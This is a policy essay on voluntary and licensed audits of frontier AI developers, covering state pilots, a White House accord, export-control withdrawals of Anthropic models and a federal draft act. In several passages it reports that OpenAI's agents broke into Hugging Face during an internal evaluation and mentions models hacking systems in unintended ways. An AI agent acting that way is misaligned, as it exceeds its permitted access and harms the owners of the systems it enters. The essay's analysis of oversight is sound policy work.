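Two other states are trying to learn more before they commit, according to AI Frontiers' 2026 essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has created a multiyear pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

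A study is cheap and commits Virginia to nothing, but the commission will have to rely mostly on expert opinion and evidence from other industries because AI has no mature market of this kind to examine. Connecticut's pilot can show how IVOs and developers behave. With at most five IVOs, it should also be easier to close than a large permanent scheme whose members had come to depend on it. However, the pilot may make it harder for people harmed by a certified system to win compensation, even if the state later decides that the certificates meant little.

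Virginia could save money by waiting for Connecticut's results. Developers sell many of the same systems in both states, so much of what Connecticut learned about IVOs would probably apply in Virginia. Waiting would only help if Connecticut collects and publishes useful evidence.

### Would the riskiest developers volunteer?

In the self-driving example, the complete defence saves the developer $2.8 million if its software has a 10% chance of causing an accident. A safer developer, whose software has a 1% chance, would save only $100,000. A strong legal shield therefore does attract risky developers, but they go to the certifier that is easiest to satisfy.

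Under the signed law, a risky developer has more reason to avoid verification than one that expects a good report. Suppose a good auditor would find a fault that the developer could not afford to fix, and the report would raise the family's chance of winning its lawsuit from 60% to 90%. The developer's expected damages would then rise from $3 million to $4.5 million.

If good audits became normal, customers could treat the lack of one as a warning, at least about faults that would hurt them. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary agreements, a developer that refused to promise safety could no longer exploit a safe rival, but a developer that avoids California's scheme can still race ahead of those that join.

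The state could add some pressure by buying AI only from developers that an IVO has assessed. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have had the commission recommend rules for state purchases, but the signed law omits this. The AI Frontiers essay recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because developers choose and pay IVOs, whereas insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. This requirement would also apply to developers that never volunteer for assessment, although insurers would consider only the losses they cover.

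### How to tell whether it works

Comparing the accident records of developers that volunteer with those of developers that do not would be misleading. Suppose there are 100 developers. Half have a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, and the other half a 5% chance. If 40 of the safer ones and 10 of the riskier ones volunteer, the average risk is 1.8% among the volunteers and 4.2% among the rest. The volunteers would have fewer than half as many incidents even if the audits achieved nothing.

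If more developers applied than the IVOs could handle, Connecticut could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. The lottery would make the comparison fair, but there would probably be too few incidents to learn much. To have an 80% chance of detecting that audits had halved the yearly risk of an incident from 4% to 2%, the state would need more than 1,100 developers in each group.

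Testing the IVOs would be much easier. The state could plant known faults in systems and count how many each IVO found. About 30 planted faults per IVO would usually be enough to tell a detection rate of 90% from one of 60%. The state could also assign developers to IVOs at random for the first year or two, and then let them choose. If developers moved to the IVOs that had found the fewest faults, this would be strong evidence against Hadfield and Clark's claim that private regulators would not compete on quality. If developers stayed or moved to better IVOs, the objection would be much weaker.

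California has made its scheme harder to evaluate. Under the January 2026 version of SB 813, IVOs would have reported the overall results of their assessments, the remedies they prescribed and whether companies carried them out. Under the signed law, their annual reports need only cover their methods, relevant changes to their governance or funding, and changes to their applications. Unless the agency asks for more, California could run the scheme for years without learning whether any IVO had given a developer a bad report.

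## The White House accord and federal power over AI companies

The federal government, like California, has asked developers to volunteer for audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promises to use an outside auditor. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. But in June the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, so the government can do much more to a developer than the accord suggests.

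### What the companies promised

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", most of whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models (alignment means whether they behave as the company intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
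2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

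The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports:

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
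| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises | January 2027 |

The last commitment is the weakest. The companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates are in an awkward order. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. Its board committee may review compliance before the auditor has any findings, because even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months. The six companies also had only four weeks to hire auditors, in a field where a few hundred people work full time.

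The accord is clearer than the EU's AI Act about unreleased models. It covers models during training as well as after release, while the Act may not apply to a model still in testing. Mascellino notes that the accord's wording about hacking follows several such incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord's text, as published in Free Press Journal, contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing them. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary agreements, developers kept their promises because somebody slowed down the ones that cheated, but nobody has that job under the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

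Stan points out that the text sets no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet the deadline without ever receiving a report. Any report goes to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish any of it or send a copy to the government. Illinois at least requires a summary and a redacted report.

The accord also lets each company set the standard for its own audit, because the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended" by the company. Suppose a company designs an automatic monitor to flag one in ten suspicious actions, and it does. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended. A company whose monitor was designed to flag nine in ten but flags only seven would get a worse report.

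The White House described the auditor's job more broadly in December, when it said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That job would require testing models as well as controls. But the accord mentions only the controls, and a company that wants a cheap audit can choose the narrower reading.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, independent checks on their quality, and reports that state what they did not cover.

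Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the company would probably gain business if developers had to use accredited auditors, while smaller groups that specialise in testing models might lose business. This is a reason to be careful about accreditation as the remedy, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the accord's wording. Desai also concedes that neither assurance firms nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

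Even a strict definition of independence would not stop a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes, because the accord follows the auditee-pays model.

### The case for starting with promises

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to Duball, he argued that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

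The accord's speed is a good argument for it. If the companies meet their first deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois gave developers 18 months before its audit duties begin. The companies can also change their standards at the next meeting without waiting for a new law. What they learn could help legislators write a better law later. The signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). If AI turns out to be fairly safe, the six companies will have spent a small amount of money unnecessarily.

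The president's argument about complexity is weaker. If models are too complex for outsiders to understand, the accord's own auditors will fail too. If auditors can understand them, a government could hire the same people.

If AI turns out to be very dangerous, the accord gives nobody the power to demand stricter standards. The audited companies would have to tighten their own standards when doing so cost them most. Staff warnings may not be enough to make them do it. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The accord's board committee could help in such a case, but only if the warning reached it and its members were willing to overrule the managers.

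Commentators disagreed about how much the accord achieved. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that it was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left other questions unanswered. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

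### How the government stopped two models

The argument for early rules depends on the government losing influence as companies become entrenched, which the events of June 2026 seem to contradict. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. These dates come from an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The withdrawal lasted 19 days. By comparison, the FDA took more than two years to remove the drug Makena from the market after proposing to do so.

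Export controls require a company to get a licence from the Commerce Department before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs, so it can act faster than most other federal powers allow. Congress has also exempted these decisions from much of the court review that applies to other agencies' decisions.

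Export controls are a poor fit for AI safety because they depend on who receives a technology and where. Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, which would explain why Americans lost access too. A company that could check might keep serving Americans, including criminals. It is also debatable whether using a model on the developer's servers counts as receiving an export, since the model never leaves those servers.

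On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This came two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its own market. OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration but has not disclosed any formal order.

### A voluntary framework or a licence?

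In early June, before either intervention, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" through which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. Thirty days is barely longer than the minimum the European code suggests for most outside evaluations.

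The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so, because it relied on no existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one. The courts would quickly block a mandatory licence that had no statutory basis. But export-control laws already gave the administration a way to stop Anthropic without the order.

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the system as involuntary licensing in practice, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the political left, and the Lawfare analysis reach similar conclusions. A developer may legally release a model without showing it to the government first, but after June it has good reason to think the government might then stop the release.

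This arrangement falls short of ordinary licensing, in which applicants know what they must prove, how long the decision should take and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

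Keeping the criteria secret also weakens the accord. Permission to release a model is worth far more to a developer than any fee or fine in Illinois, so it could be a strong incentive for audits. The government could, for example, promise a shorter review to developers whose auditors had tested a model thoroughly and shared the results. But a developer that cannot see the criteria does not know whether a good audit would help, and may do better to spend the money on lobbying.

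### Stopping a release and knowing when to do it

It is unclear whether the government's quick interventions in June were wise. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called them an overreaction to predictable concerns. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, he said officials had not hired the necessary experts because they had dismissed the risks, which left them with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan is not a neutral judge of the Trump administration, but the government has not published evidence that would let anyone check whether the models were dangerous on 12 June or what had changed by 1 July.

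The value of the power to stop a model depends on evidence about which models are dangerous. Suppose that one new model in 20 is dangerous and would cause $10 billion of harm, and that stopping any new model costs $1 billion in lost use. Stopping a model is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10%. Without evidence, that chance is 5% for every model, so the government should stop none of them and gains nothing from having the power to do so.

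If an auditor finds 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a model it flags has a 24% chance of being dangerous, so the government should stop the model. If the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of safe models, that chance would be only 9.5%, and the government should ignore the flag.

Stopping a product that many people depend on costs more, so it requires better evidence. With the same 60% detection rate, the requirements are:

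| Cost of stopping the model | Chance of danger needed | Highest acceptable rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 28% |
| $2 billion | 20% | 13% |
| $5 billion | 50% | 3% |
| $10 billion or more | Stopping is never worthwhile | None |

The alarm indicated a 24% chance of danger, which justified stopping a new model but would not justify withdrawing a product if withdrawal would cost $5 billion. If it would cost $10 billion, withdrawal would not be justified even if the danger were certain.

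Anthropic's models belong near the top of this table because they were new, and most customers could presumably go back to the models they had used a few weeks before. The episode therefore shows that a large developer cannot easily defy the government over a new release, but it leaves open whether the government could withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for two years, which is where entrenchment should matter most.

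Control over releases also does nothing about the danger a model poses before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, during an internal evaluation, a few weeks after the government showed it could restrict what OpenAI sold. To prevent such incidents, officials or auditors would have to know what a company was doing while it trained and tested its models.

Stratfor warns that restricting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. This harm is real, but its size also depends on the evidence available about which models are dangerous. A review that held up only dangerous models would do far less of this harm than one that delayed every release.

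### Federal licences for auditors

A proposal in Congress would give the government more of the knowledge it lacked in June. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would require every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed IVO, whereas California and Connecticut let developers choose whether to hire one.

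Reports differ on who would license the IVOs. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls them "state-licensed", which could suggest 50 different licensing systems. But the sponsors' own *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal Commerce Department, would license them. Cybersecurity Dive also names CAISI. IAPP may have been using "state" to mean the government.

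The audits would be broader than those in Illinois. An IVO would check whether the developer had followed its own framework and whether that framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. A developer could therefore follow its framework and still fail. The audits would take place twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked for one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Annual audits, as in Illinois, would fall further behind new models.

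IVOs would report to CAISI, so it would no longer depend on what a developer chose to disclose. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers, and would let it pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale. This would partly address Khan's complaint.

Penalties would also be much larger than in Illinois. According to IAPP, a developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. If a developer earned an extra $20 million by skipping a week of safety tests, a three-week violation could cost it more than it had gained, provided the government found out. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, about 120 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. The federal government and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction.

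The incentives for auditors are less convincing. Developers would still hire their own IVO, and nobody could sue an IVO for losses caused by a model it had audited. This immunity might persuade careful firms to enter a market where one mistake could otherwise ruin them, but it also means a careless IVO could lose little besides its licence. CAISI could revoke the licence for a serious lack of independence, obsolete methods or breaking the rules, but the sponsors' summary does not list missing a danger as a ground. The director could order extra audits, and having a second IVO repeat the first one's work would at least give CAISI a way to check it.

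### What would happen to state laws

For three years after it became law, the act would override any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. It would leave in place laws on the use of AI, general laws and ordinary lawsuits. The act would probably override the Illinois audit requirement, and New York's if it passed. California's scheme is harder to classify, because it is voluntary and mostly affects lawsuits about harm.

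Replacing the Illinois audits with stricter federal ones would be a good exchange for anyone who wants thorough auditing, and developers would have one set of rules to follow. The danger is that CAISI might license weak IVOs or revoke no licences, while the states could not try anything better. The three-year limit reduces this danger, because state laws would apply again unless Congress extended the ban. But at the current pace, AI time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in those three years.

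The override has met opposition in Congress. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democrats' commission on AI also criticised the draft as inadequate.

The draft has not become law. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus had been "elusive".
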